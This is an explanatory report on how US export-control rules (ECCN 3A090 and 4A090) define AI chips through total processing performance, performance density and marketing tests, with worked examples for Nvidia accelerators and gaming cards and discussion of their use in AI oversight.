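# Export-control definitions of AI chips: how they identify and exclude computing power, and where they fall short

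## What an AI chip is and why governments classify chips

Export-control definitions of AI chips are the legal tests governments use to decide which computer chips matter for artificial intelligence (AI), and so which foreign buyers need permission to obtain them. The best-known test comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on commercial technology. BIS introduced it in October 2022 and has revised it several times since. The test sorts chips by measurable properties, such as how fast they do arithmetic, and partly by the uses their makers market them for. In the preamble to its first large revision, BIS (2023) said the test was needed because AI models trained on advanced chips can help a state design weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and because China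 wants the chips in order to overtake the United States militarily.

Researchers who want governments to oversee AI development have also proposed using the same or similar tests to decide which data centres (buildings that house thousands of computers) inspectors should examine.

### Processors and the arithmetic of AI

A processor is a chip that carries out instructions on data. The central processing unit (CPU), which runs the operating system and most programs in a laptop or server, has relatively few but powerful cores that work quickly through long, varied series of instructions. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers designed it to draw images, which requires running the same calculation for millions of pixels. The design also suits neural networks, the kind of program behind current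 AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) attributes the start of the "deep learning" era, around 2010 to 2012, to researchers' first use of GPUs for training.

The fit comes from matrix multiplication. A neural network stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers, its weights, in tables that mathematicians call matrices. To process a piece of text, the computer turns the text into lists of numbers and multiplies those lists by one matrix after another. If a list holds the numbers x₁ to xₙ, each number in the result is a sum of products:

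yᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ

where the w's are the weights in one row of the matrix. A matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns therefore takes 100 million multiplications, and nearly as many additions, for a single list. No row's sum depends on any other row's, so a chip with thousands of arithmetic units can work on thousands of sums at the same time. A CPU can do this work too and will reach the same answer. It just does far fewer of the sums at once.

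An AI accelerator is more specialised still. Its designers give much of the chip's area to circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one step, and they support short, low-precision number formats that are precise enough for neural networks. Trade names are a poor guide to what a chip is for. Nvidia still calls its H100, the usual example of an AI accelerator, a GPU, though it is a poor choice for playing games, and Google's accelerators were never derived from graphics chips. Sastry and colleagues reserve "AI chips" for high-end, data-centre-grade chips aimed at AI uses, a definition that depends on both what a chip can do and what its maker intends it for. They estimate that in 2022 such chips made up under 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. The share is probably higher now, since most of the recent boom in AI data centres came after that estimate.

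Developers use these chips for training and inference. In training, the computer runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating these steps over a very large amount of data. In inference, the weights stay fixed and the model produces output, such as the next word of an answer. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per word as inference with the same model, because the computer also has to work backwards through the network to calculate each adjustment.

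The larger difference between training and inference is scale. Sastry and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations. They give the H100's peak speed as 990 trillion operations a second, of which a real training run might achieve 30%. At that rate, a single H100 would need more than 2,000 years to train GPT-4, and 10,000 of them would need about eleven weeks. One copy of a finished model can run on a small number of chips. Inference still takes up most AI computing in total because so many people use the models at once; Amazon's cloud division once estimated it at 90% of its workload. But a company can spread out these many small jobs, while a large training run has usually required thousands of accelerators working together. Training is therefore easier to identify than inference under a rule based on hardware.

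### How a control list works

BIS gives every entry on its Commerce Control List a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). According to BIS's guide for exporters, *Classify your item*, the first digit gives the broad category, the letter gives the product group, and the last three digits identify the entry. ECCN 3A090 covers advanced chips, and ECCN 4A090 covers machines that contain them. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the original scope of 4A090 as computers, electronic assemblies and components containing 3A090 chips. A server's legal status therefore depends on its processors, and a seller cannot avoid the rule by shipping the chips inside a server.

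Whether a sale needs a licence depends on more than the code. After finding the code, the exporter looks up the reason for control and checks whether it applies to the destination country. The International Trade Administration, another arm of the Commerce Department, recommends this order. The recipient and the intended use can also trigger a licence requirement.

Whether an AI chip needs an export licence has depended heavily on its destination. In October 2022 the new licence requirement for 4A090 computers applied only to China. A year later BIS extended its chip controls to more groups of countries, including all those under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand in November 2026, with an exemption for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United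 States. Adding those five countries changed which sales need a licence but not the chips' technical classification.

An export that needs permission may still be allowed. Under its 2023 policy, BIS presumed that it would refuse applications for the arms-embargoed countries and Macau and grant most others. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes a newer policy under which BIS considers exports of some covered chips (chips that meet the definition) to China case by case.

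The exporter normally classifies its own product. It can ask the manufacturer for the ECCN, work the code out from technical data, or request an official ruling from BIS. A product under BIS's jurisdiction that matches no entry is classed as EAR99, as most commercial goods are, and can usually be exported without a licence. Because the people who apply the definition often work for the company that could lose the sale, it helps if the definition uses figures that anyone can find on a data sheet and check later.

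BIS's rules have not always been easy to follow. One commenter on the 2022 rule complained that only a small circle of specialists could understand it, and warned that other firms would either unknowingly break it or hold back legitimate sales to be safe. BIS disputed the complaint but still rewrote 3A090 to simplify the calculation.

### The case for governing AI through hardware

A training run needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, which the policy literature calls "compute". Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern, mostly because it is physical. Once somebody has published an algorithm or a dataset, others can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. A chip, by contrast, can be in only one place,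 and the capacity one user is using is unavailable to others. Whoever holds the chip can also cut off a user, if only by unplugging the network cable.

Chips can also be counted, and each model's speed and memory are published. Large collections of them are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a power capacity above roughly 100 megawatts in 2023, the size class of the site where GPT-4 was trained.

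AI chips also have a concentrated supply chain, so a government that wants to know where they go can begin by asking a few firms. Sastry and colleagues collected figures from 2020 to 2023 showing that Nvidia designed over 90% of data-centre GPUs, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced chips produced for outside customers, and a single Dutch company, ASML, built the lithography machines on which TSMC depends. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this with nuclear trade. The nuclear goods that exporting states jointly control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. The exact shares will have changed since, but the argument holds as long as the number of firms stays small.

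How people use the chips is much harder to observe. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the alternatives to classifying chips by type. An electricity meter can reveal a large computing site, but its readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Software that classifies workloads by their power use, network traffic and similar traces has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only in cloud services whose operators cooperate, and nobody has tested it systematically against users who disguise their work. Legal thresholds on the amount of computing that goes into a model, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act, depend on figures that developers report themselves. Classifying chips by type is attractive mainly because an outsider can establish the type before anyone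 switches the machine on, without reading the owner's code.

Computing power measures capacity rather than use, and even proponents of the capacity argument concede that it has limits. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took under 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of the GPT-4 level or less. Researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's openly available models with $200 and one GPU. Sastry and colleagues conclude that hardware governance suits risks from a small number of very large general models but will miss specialised ones. Ansari objects that export controls presuppose that someone can verify what a buyer does after the sale, detect resale through third countries and stop buyers from pooling weaker chips, but do not themselves provide these abilities.

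### Two meanings of exclusion

"Exclusion" has two meanings in this debate, and Sastry and colleagues use both. They call compute "excludable", meaning that a government or an owner can keep somebody from using chips. They also recommend that governments "exclude" small-scale and non-AI computing from governance, meaning that they leave gaming computers, phones and ordinary servers alone to protect privacy and the wider economy. Export rules exclude in the first sense, by keeping buyers away from chips. Oversight rules, such as those in a treaty under which states inspect each other's AI data centres, have to exclude most hardware in the second sense, because inspectors could not check it all. The same definition can serve both purposes, which are easy to confuse, but a chip that falls outside it can probably ship without a licence under an export rule and goes uninspected under an oversight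 rule.

Renting complicates even the export sense, because customers can rent chips they are not allowed to buy. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now covers large-scale renting.

Any definition will make mistakes in both directions. A false exclusion occurs when a definition leaves out hardware or a data centre that can do the AI work the rule is meant to cover. For example, a rule that counts only data-centre chips would miss a company that fills a rack with gaming graphics cards and uses them to run a language model for its customers. A false inclusion occurs when hardware or a data centre is counted as relevant to AI but does other work. If a weather service buys accelerators to solve the equations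 in its forecasts, a rule based on chip type would count its machine room as an AI site.

The harm from these mistakes depends on the rule's purpose. If an export rule misses a chip, buyers can get a processor that the government wanted to withhold. BIS can stop further sales by amending the entry, but it cannot recall chips that have already shipped. If an oversight rule misses a type of chip, it misses every building that holds only that type, whether the building has 50 chips or 50,000. This mistake also takes a long time to discover, because the people who might notice it have no reason to visit.

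False inclusions burden exporters with paperwork and delays, and sometimes lose them the customer. One member of Congress forwarded to BIS a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill any gap left by an overbroad rule. In an oversight scheme, false inclusions send inspectors into weather services and university laboratories, which puts privacy and trade secrets at risk and takes up time the inspectors need elsewhere. Export control and oversight therefore favor different definitions. BIS says it wants its controls "as focused as possible" and has American sellers to consider, so it has reason to define AI chips more narrowly than an inspector would.

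## How the US rule scores a chip

BIS scores each chip with two numbers that an exporter can work out from published specifications. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic the chip can do in a second. Performance density is TPP per square millimetre of silicon. ECCN 3A090 uses the two numbers to place the most powerful chips in paragraph 3A090.a and a band of chips below them in 3A090.b.

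BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full entry, including the notes that explain both calculations. BIS amended the control list again in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. That rule changed what chip factories must presume about certain customers' designs and, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), removed two licence exceptions. Neither Holland & Knight nor Morrison Foerster reports any change to the thresholds or formulas.

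### Total processing performance

The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which BIS writes as D = A × B + C. Matrix multiplication repeats this step once for every weight. Chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so one multiply-accumulate appears on a data sheet as two operations. The 2 in the formula follows that convention. An exporter can therefore take the operations per second from the data sheet (TOPS for whole numbers, TFLOPS for numbers with a fractional part) and multiply by the bit length, without doubling again.

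The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits to limit rounding errors. The rule counts only the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication, and uses the longer one if they differ. BIS gives the example that a chip reaches a threshold of 4,800 with 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

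Most AI accelerators work in several number formats. The exporter calculates the TPP for each format and uses the highest. Otherwise, a seller could pick the format with the lowest score. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists a peak of 67 trillion operations a second at 64 bits, the precision that physicists and engineers often need. That would give the chip a TPP of 4,288, below the 4,800 threshold, even though its TPP at 16 bits is more than three times as high.

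If an integrated circuit contains several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores. BIS does not define a processing unit, so it is somewhat unclear how to score a chip with more than one kind. The H100, for example, has matrix circuits, which multiply whole blocks of numbers, and ordinary graphics-style arithmetic units, which peak at 67 trillion operations a second at 32 bits. Counting the arithmetic units would add 2,144 to the H100's TPP, but the figure usually quoted leaves them out. This makes no difference for the H100, which is far above every threshold, but it could decide whether a chip that scores 4,500 on its matrix circuits alone falls under 3A090.a or 3A090.b.

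Data sheets also list speeds that depend on sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero. Recent Nvidia accelerators can double their peak speed if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Few developers prepare their models this way, but Nvidia's main figures for the H100 assume it, including the 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second. Nvidia says in a footnote that the speed without sparsity is half as high. BIS requires the speed for dense matrices, where the chip skips nothing, so an exporter who doesn't halve Nvidia's number will get a TPP twice as high as it should be. BIS wrote this requirement for chips that process both sparse and dense matrices, and did not explain how to score a chip built only for sparse ones.

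The peak rate should be the highest theoretically possible, and BIS assumes that this is the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. (The printed rule says "annual or brochure", evidently a misprint.) The two values could differ if a manufacturer advertised less than its chip can do. BIS does not say which would then apply, but a firm that understated its chip's speed would need BIS, which wrote the rule, to accept the reading that favors the firm.

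### Performance density

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a larger wafer, and one package may hold several. The applicable area, in square millimetres, is the whole area of every logic die made with non-planar transistors. Logic dies do calculations rather than store data. Non-planar transistors rise above the surface of the silicon as fins or sheets, and leading manufacturers adopted them for logic at about the 16-nanometre and 14-nanometre generations. The memory stacks beside an accelerator's processor therefore do not count, and neither does a supporting die made with older, planar transistors. If they did, a manufacturer could lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap, older dies to the package.

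If a die counts, its whole area is included, even on-chip memory, communication circuits and parts that the manufacturer has switched off. Switched-off parts are common. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, has 128 blocks of arithmetic units on its die but uses only 108, partly so that Nvidia can sell dies with small defects. The idle blocks add area without adding TPP. A manufacturer can also switch off parts of an existing design to make a deliberately slower chip with a lower density.

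A chip made entirely with older, planar transistors has no applicable area, so calculating its density would mean dividing by zero. The natural reading is that the density thresholds do not apply and only the TPP test does, but BIS has not explained this in the notes. This gap matters little in practice because planar chips are slow and use a lot of power for the work they do.

Density has been part of the rule only since October 2023. It replaced a threshold for interconnect speed (the rate at which chips exchange data), as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains.

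### The thresholds and what they catch

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any | Large, fast accelerators |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Smaller chips with equally dense computing power |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Slowed-down or less advanced large chips |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Medium-sized chips of intermediate density |

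Below a TPP of 4,800, all of this applies only to chips designed or marketed for data centres.

The A100 is a useful example because it scores just above the two highest thresholds. Nvidia gives its peak speed as 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and its die area as 826 mm². Its TPP is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04. It would fall under 3A090.a on either test.

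Suppose Nvidia cut the A100 design in half. Each half would have an area of 413 mm² and a TPP of 2,496, well under 4,800, and a customer could buy two in place of one A100. The density would still be 6.04, so each half would fall under 3A090.a.2. The density test is meant to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of smaller chips, but it stops working when the chips are small enough. A quarter of an A100 would have a TPP of 1,248, below the floor of 1,600, so neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b would apply. BIS needs some floor because phone and laptop processors are also dense, but the floor lets a determined buyer use small chips if the cost and trouble of connecting them are acceptable.

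If Nvidia instead slowed the A100 by 4%, its TPP would fall below 4,800 and its density to about 5.8, which would put it in 3A090.b.1. To take the chip out of 3A090 entirely, Nvidia would have to bring its TPP below 2,400, which at 16 bits means fewer than 150 trillion operations a second, less than half the original speed. Its density would then be about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold in 3A090.b.2. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has a TPP of 2,368 and also falls below both thresholds.

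A chip with a TPP of 2,400 falls below the lowest density threshold, 1.6, only if it contains more than 1,500 mm² of modern logic. Standard lithography machines cannot print a die larger than about 858 mm² in one exposure, so no ordinary single-die chip made with modern transistors can escape 3A090.b.1 through low density. The exemption can apply only to a package with several dies, or a chip assembled from several exposures, that does little arithmetic for its size, and making one to avoid a licence would be expensive.

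Whether a chip falls under 3A090.a or 3A090.b affects what its seller has to do. Mondaq describes a "gray zone" of chips below the main threshold whose sellers have to notify BIS in advance. BIS created a licence exception for them, Notified Advanced Computing, which in the 2025 text is open to data-centre chips under 3A090.b but not to those under 3A090.a. BIS can thus monitor sales of gray-zone chips, and object to some, without requiring a full application for each.

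### The H100 and Blackwell

For the H100, half of Nvidia's sparse figure is 989.5 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. At 8 bits the dense peak is 1,979 trillion. Both lead to the same score:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H100's die measures 814 mm², so its performance density is about 19.4. As a rough check on its TPP, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP corresponds to about 750 H100s, which implies about 16,000 each.

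These numbers are for the version of the H100 that Nvidia mounts in its eight-chip servers. The plug-in card version uses less power and has fewer active units, with a dense 16-bit peak of about 756 trillion operations per second. Its die is the same size, but its TPP is about 12,100 and its density is 14.9. The score therefore depends on the specifications of the particular product, and an exporter cannot classify a chip from its design name.

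Blackwell, the generation after the H100, puts two large dies in one package and connects them so closely that programs treat them as a single GPU. Nvidia's figures for an eight-chip B200 server imply a dense 16-bit peak of about 2,250 trillion operations a second for each package, or a TPP of about 36,000. Nvidia gives no exact die area but says each die is as large as lithography allows, and that limit is 858 mm². The two dies therefore total at most 1,716 mm², which makes the density at least about 21.

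| Chip | Dense 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Applicable area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 |
| H100 (server version) | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |
| B200 (two dies) | about 2,250 | about 36,000 | at most 1,716 | at least 21 |

Most of Blackwell's higher TPP comes from the second die. Each die scores about 18,000, only 14% more than an H100. The A100 exceeded the fixed threshold of 4,800 by 4%, while a B200 scores seven and a half times the threshold. As ordinary processors get faster, more of them will also exceed this threshold, which BIS set around the performance of the leading accelerators of 2020.

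### Peak and achieved performance

TPP measures a chip's peak performance, which it would reach only if its arithmetic units were always busy. They are often idle because data must first arrive from memory and from other chips. Sastry and colleagues therefore assume that a training run achieves 30% of peak.

In inference, the gap between peak and actual speed can be far larger. The H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory, so it has to perform about 295 operations on each byte (989.5 ÷ 3.35) to keep its arithmetic units busy at 16 bits. When a large model writes an answer for a single user, the chip has to read every weight again for each new word. It uses each two-byte weight for one multiplication and one addition, which is one operation per byte. This limits its speed to 3.35 trillion operations a second, about a third of 1% of the peak. Operators get much closer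 to the peak by answering hundreds of users at once, since one reading of the weights then serves all of them.

TPP can therefore be a misleading way to rank chips for this kind of work. The H100's TPP is 3.2 times that of the A100, but for a single user it should generate text only about 1.6 times as fast as the larger-memory A100, which reads about 2.04 trillion bytes a second from memory. A chip with a low TPP and fast memory can be good at inference and still fall outside 3A090.

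BIS still has good reasons to use peak performance. Achieved performance depends on the model, the number of chips and the skill of the programmers, so BIS would have to choose a benchmark and somebody would have to run it on every product. Sellers would have an incentive to run it badly. Better software could also raise a chip's achieved performance after export, making the result outdated. Peak performance, if the manufacturer states it honestly, is an upper limit that later software cannot raise. It works better for keeping powerful chips from a buyer than for estimating how much work a buyer can do with the chips it already has.

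### Why bit length matters

Multiplying by the bit length makes eight 4-bit operations count the same as two 16-bit ones, since both come to 32. This matches the design of Nvidia's A100, which doubles its speed each time the bit length halves. It performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, 624 trillion at 8 bits and 1,248 trillion at 4 bits, so its TPP is 4,992 at all three lengths. For chips like this, the choice of format hardly matters, and a manufacturer gains nothing by advertising one rather than another.

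The equality comes from that design choice and does not hold for circuits in general. In a simple multiplier, the amount of circuitry grows with roughly the square of the number length, so multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 256 small units, while multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes only 16. Designers who care mostly about short formats can therefore fit in more than four times as many 4-bit multipliers as 16-bit ones, though wiring and memory use up part of the gain. Nvidia did something like this in Blackwell Ultra, a later version of Blackwell. It advertises about 15,000 trillion dense operations a second at 4 bits and about 2,500 trillion at 16 bits, a ratio of six. The TPP is therefore 60,000 at 4 bits and 40,000 at 16 bits. The official score is the higher value, which is 50% above the one relevant to a developer training at 16 bits.

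Eight 4-bit multiplications score the same as two 16-bit ones, but they apply eight of a neural network's weights instead of two. Developers often shorten a finished model's weights to 4 bits with little loss in quality, and for such a model the eight short operations do four times as much useful work. Short formats work less well for training, and most developers have kept to 16 or 8 bits for the bulk of it.

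Chips suited to different tasks can have the same TPP. For example, a hypothetical 800 mm² data-centre chip that works only at 16 bits and performs 149 trillion operations a second has a TPP of 2,384. So does a chip of the same size that works only at 4 bits and performs 596 trillion. Both have a density just under 3, so neither needs a licence under 3A090. The 4-bit chip would be a poor choice for training, but it could run a model whose numbers are shortened to 4 bits up to four times as fast as the 16-bit chip, if its memory kept up.

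Multiplying speed by bit length is a compromise that reduces two problems with simpler measures. If BIS counted operations regardless of bit length, a modest processor for running small models would score higher than a powerful one for training large models. If it counted only 16-bit operations, a manufacturer could leave out 16-bit support and sell an inference chip of any size.

Because TPP multiplies operations per second by bit length, longer formats score higher at the same speed. A processor built only for 64-bit scientific work reaches a TPP of 4,800 at just 75 trillion operations a second, even if it has no circuits for AI formats. In a rule about AI, covering this chip would be a mistake, though BIS might disagree because it introduced the controls partly to limit supercomputing.

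### Chips with unusual designs

The BIS rule covers chiplets, the small dies that manufacturers combine in one package. ECCN 3A090 refers to an older entry, 3A001, for examples of integrated circuits, which include multichip circuits, and the area formula refers to logic dies in the plural. An exporter therefore adds up the TPP and area of all the relevant dies in a package. Four quarter-sized A100s in one package would have a combined TPP of 4,992 and fall under 3A090.a. If they were sold in four separate packages, each would fall outside 3A090.a, even if the customer mounted them side by side on one board.

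A chip's score also depends on whether the silicon is sold as one piece or many, as wafer-sized chips show. The American company Cerebras makes a processor from a single 46,225 mm² piece of silicon and advertises 125,000 trillion operations a second for its third version. Even if sparsity accounted for nine-tenths of that figure, the chip's TPP at 16 bits would be about 200,000, which would put it under 3A090.a.1 regardless of its density, then only about 4.3. If Cerebras cut the wafer into 300 mm² pieces and sold them separately, each would score about 1,300 and fall outside the controls. The formula needs no special provision for wafer-sized chips, but it counts each as a single chip, so an inspector would learn very little about computing power by counting chips.

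BIS lists programmable chips in the notes to 3A090, together with GPUs, neural processors, in-memory processors and many other types, so renaming a product does not take it off the list. Programmable chips are harder to score because the buyer decides after the sale how to arrange the circuits, so nobody can measure their AI speed at the factory. The exporter has to rely on the maximum speed that the manufacturer claims.

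Analogue processors are the hardest case. They represent numbers as voltages or currents and use the physics of the circuit to multiply and add them. Optical processors do something similar with light. The current entry covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units", but a purely analogue multiplier is not digital and has no obvious bit length.

The October 2022 version of 3A090 had a separate paragraph for analogue circuits that scored each of their operations as if it were 8 bits long. In October 2023 BIS replaced the old paragraphs with the simpler text, which has no special treatment for analogue circuits. BIS may not have meant to release analogue chips from control, because the list of covered types includes in-memory processors, which do their arithmetic where they store the weights, and many of these are analogue.

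An official could reasonably argue that the rule covers such a chip. Practical analogue processors contain digital circuits to control them and to convert numbers into voltages and back, so they probably have at least one digital processing unit. BIS then requires the exporter to add up "all processing units", without repeating the word "digital", and the converters have a definite bit length that could go into the formula. A manufacturer could reply that "digital" in the opening words limits everything that follows. The same argument applies to optical chips, which count as integrated circuits under 3A001. An older entry, 4A004, covers complete optical computers, but defines them narrowly. The notes to 3A090 do not settle the dispute, so a manufacturer that wanted certainty would have to ask BIS for a ruling. The gap matters little as long as no analogue or optical chip competes with the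 H100 in large-scale AI work.

### From the chip to the server

Few customers buy a bare chip. Nvidia usually mounts H100s on boards, and a server manufacturer combines a board with CPUs, network equipment and cooling. ECCN 4A090, the entry for such products, is divided in the same way as the chip entry. A product with a 3A090.a chip falls under 4A090.a, and a product with a 3A090.b chip falls under 4A090.b, even if it contains only one such chip.

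4A090 alone would leave a gap, because many servers are already classified elsewhere on the list. Almost all of them can encrypt data, for example, and equipment with encryption usually falls under ECCN 5A002 or 5A992. In 2022 BIS extended the control to any other item on the list that met or exceeded the limits in 3A090 or 4A090, leaving exporters to work out which entries that included. In 2023 it replaced that wording with new .z paragraphs in nine ECCNs. An encrypting server with H100s is now 5A002.z or 5A992.z. It keeps the code for its encryption, and the z shows that it also contains a covered chip. The other codes cover electronic components, several kinds of computer and encryption software.

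In its guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) groups these products with the chips as "advanced computing items" and applies the same licence requirement to all of them. If a chip is excluded from 3A090 because it is slow enough and its maker does not sell it for data centres, that chip does not bring a server containing it under 4A090 or a .z paragraph. High-bandwidth memory has its own paragraph, 3A090.c, but merely containing such memory does not bring a server under a .z paragraph.

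Exporters classify a server chip by chip, without adding up the chips' TPP. They must give each item's total TPP when they apply for a licence, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations from August 2026, but by then they have already classified the item. For example, a server with eight data-centre chips, each with a TPP of 2,300 and a density of 2.8, has a total TPP of 18,400, more than an H100's. The server is not covered because none of its chips is.

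## Gaming cards, CPUs and the test of what a chip is sold for

A gaming card and a data-centre accelerator can contain the same silicon, so speed and density alone would bring many gaming cards under 3A090. BIS added Note 2 to the entry in October 2023 to avoid this. The note exempts a chip if its TPP is below 4,800 and it is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". BIS explained that without the note, its wider thresholds would catch more and more ordinary chips as they got faster.

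A chip has to meet both halves of the marketing condition. A gaming chip advertised to cloud providers loses the exemption, and a chip designed for servers does not qualify even if it is advertised to gamers. Under the note, the buyer's intended use does not matter. The 2023 text did not define "marketed" or explain whether a reseller's advertising counts. BIS evidently saw the difficulty, because in the same rule it asked the public how to define these chips more precisely.

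For a destination where the chip controls apply, an exporter can work through the entry like this:

- The maker designed or markets the chip for data centres.
  - It meets the thresholds of 3A090.a: the exporter needs a licence.
  - It meets only the thresholds of 3A090.b: the chip is covered, but a licence exception may be available.
  - It meets neither: 3A090 does not apply.
- The maker neither designed nor markets the chip for data centres.
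  - Its TPP is 4,800 or more: it falls under 3A090.a, but a licence exception may be available.
  - Its TPP is below 4,800: 3A090 does not apply, whatever the chip's density.

A chip that ends up outside 3A090 may still need a licence under some other entry.

### The licence exceptions

Gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more are also eligible for Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), the exception for gray-zone data-centre chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) split off a second exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), for sales that need no advance notice. According to BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, NAC applies to exports to Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China, and to companies headquartered there, wherever they operate. ACA applies to the other destinations in the 2023 controls and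 to transfers within China.

To use NAC, a seller needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to object. BIS's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available* requires the seller to give the chip's TPP and density and attach a data sheet or similar document showing how the maker designed and markets the chip. Each notice can name only one end user. Military users are excluded, and sanctions close the exceptions to countries including Russia and Iran.

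BIS's *15 CFR Part 740* still listed both NAC and ACA in August 2026. The rule of 19 November removed two licence exceptions, so a seller who wants to rely on NAC or ACA should check the current text first. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports 2026 guidance that exporters should keep applying for licences to supply companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, unless an exception is available. A Chinese company's office in another country therefore cannot buy a covered gaming card as freely as other companies there can.

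### One chip design, five products

Nvidia's RTX 4090, its fastest gaming card of 2022, shows how much depends on the label. Nvidia advertises 1,321 trillion operations a second at 8 bits with sparsity, or about 660.6 trillion without it:

660.6 × 8 = 5,285

The RTX 4090's total processing performance (TPP) is 10% above the 4,800 threshold, so the exemption for gaming chips does not apply. For China, Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D, which has 14,592 general arithmetic units switched on instead of the RTX 4090's 16,384. The number of matrix circuits falls in the same proportion and the clock speed is unchanged, so the TPP falls to 4,707, 2% below the threshold.

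Both cards use a chip design called AD102, with an area of about 608.5 mm². Nvidia also sells it on data-centre cards:

| Product | Sold for | TPP | Density | Result for a sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 8.7 | Covered; NAC possible |
| RTX 4090 D | Gaming | 4,707 | 7.7 | Not covered |
| L40S | Data centres | 5,864 | 9.6 | Covered; licence needed |
| L40 | Data centres | 2,896 | 4.8 | Covered; NAC possible |
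| L20 | Data centres | 1,912 | 3.1 | Not covered |

If Nvidia advertised the 4090 D for data centres, the card's density would put it in 3A090.a and every sale to China would need a licence. Because Nvidia sells it as a gaming card, it needs no licence under 3A090. Nvidia also designed the L20 for China, but as a data-centre card. The density threshold of 3.2 limits a data-centre card with as much silicon as the 4090 D to a TPP of about 1,947. Nvidia can therefore sell the same design at about two and a half times the speed if it is a gaming card.

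The official score overstates the gaming card's speed for most training. When the 4090 multiplies 16-bit numbers and keeps the running total in 32 bits, as most training software does, Nvidia limits it to half speed, about 165 trillion operations a second. At that speed, its TPP would be only 2,643. The L40S has no such limit. BIS's formula doesn't include the bit length of the running total, so it leaves out one of the main ways Nvidia separates the two products.

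### Gaming and workstation cards in 2026

The RTX 5090, which replaced the 4090 in January 2025, is further above the threshold. Nvidia advertises this generation's speeds at 4 bits with sparsity. Halving the advertised figure to remove sparsity and multiplying by four gives the TPP, which is therefore twice the advertised figure.

| Card | Advertised speed (trillions) | TPP | Status under 3A090 |
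|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | 988 | 1,976 | Exempt as a gaming card |
| RTX 5080 | 1,801 | 3,602 | Exempt as a gaming card |
| RTX 5090 D | 2,375 | 4,750 | Exempt as a gaming card |
| RTX 5090 | 3,352 | 6,704 | Covered; NAC possible |
| RTX PRO 6000, workstation edition | 4,000 | 8,000 | Covered; NAC possible |
| RTX PRO 6000, server edition | about 4,000 | about 8,000 | Covered; licence needed |

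The RTX 5070 is a mid-range card that launched at a list price of $549. Its density is about 7.5, so it would fall under 3A090.a if Nvidia sold it for data centres, which suggests that many products depend on Note 2. The 5090 D, another card made for China, has all the general arithmetic units of the 5090. Nvidia reduced only the speed of the matrix work, so gamers lose very little. In August 2025 Nvidia released a version of the 5090 D with 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and the same advertised speed.

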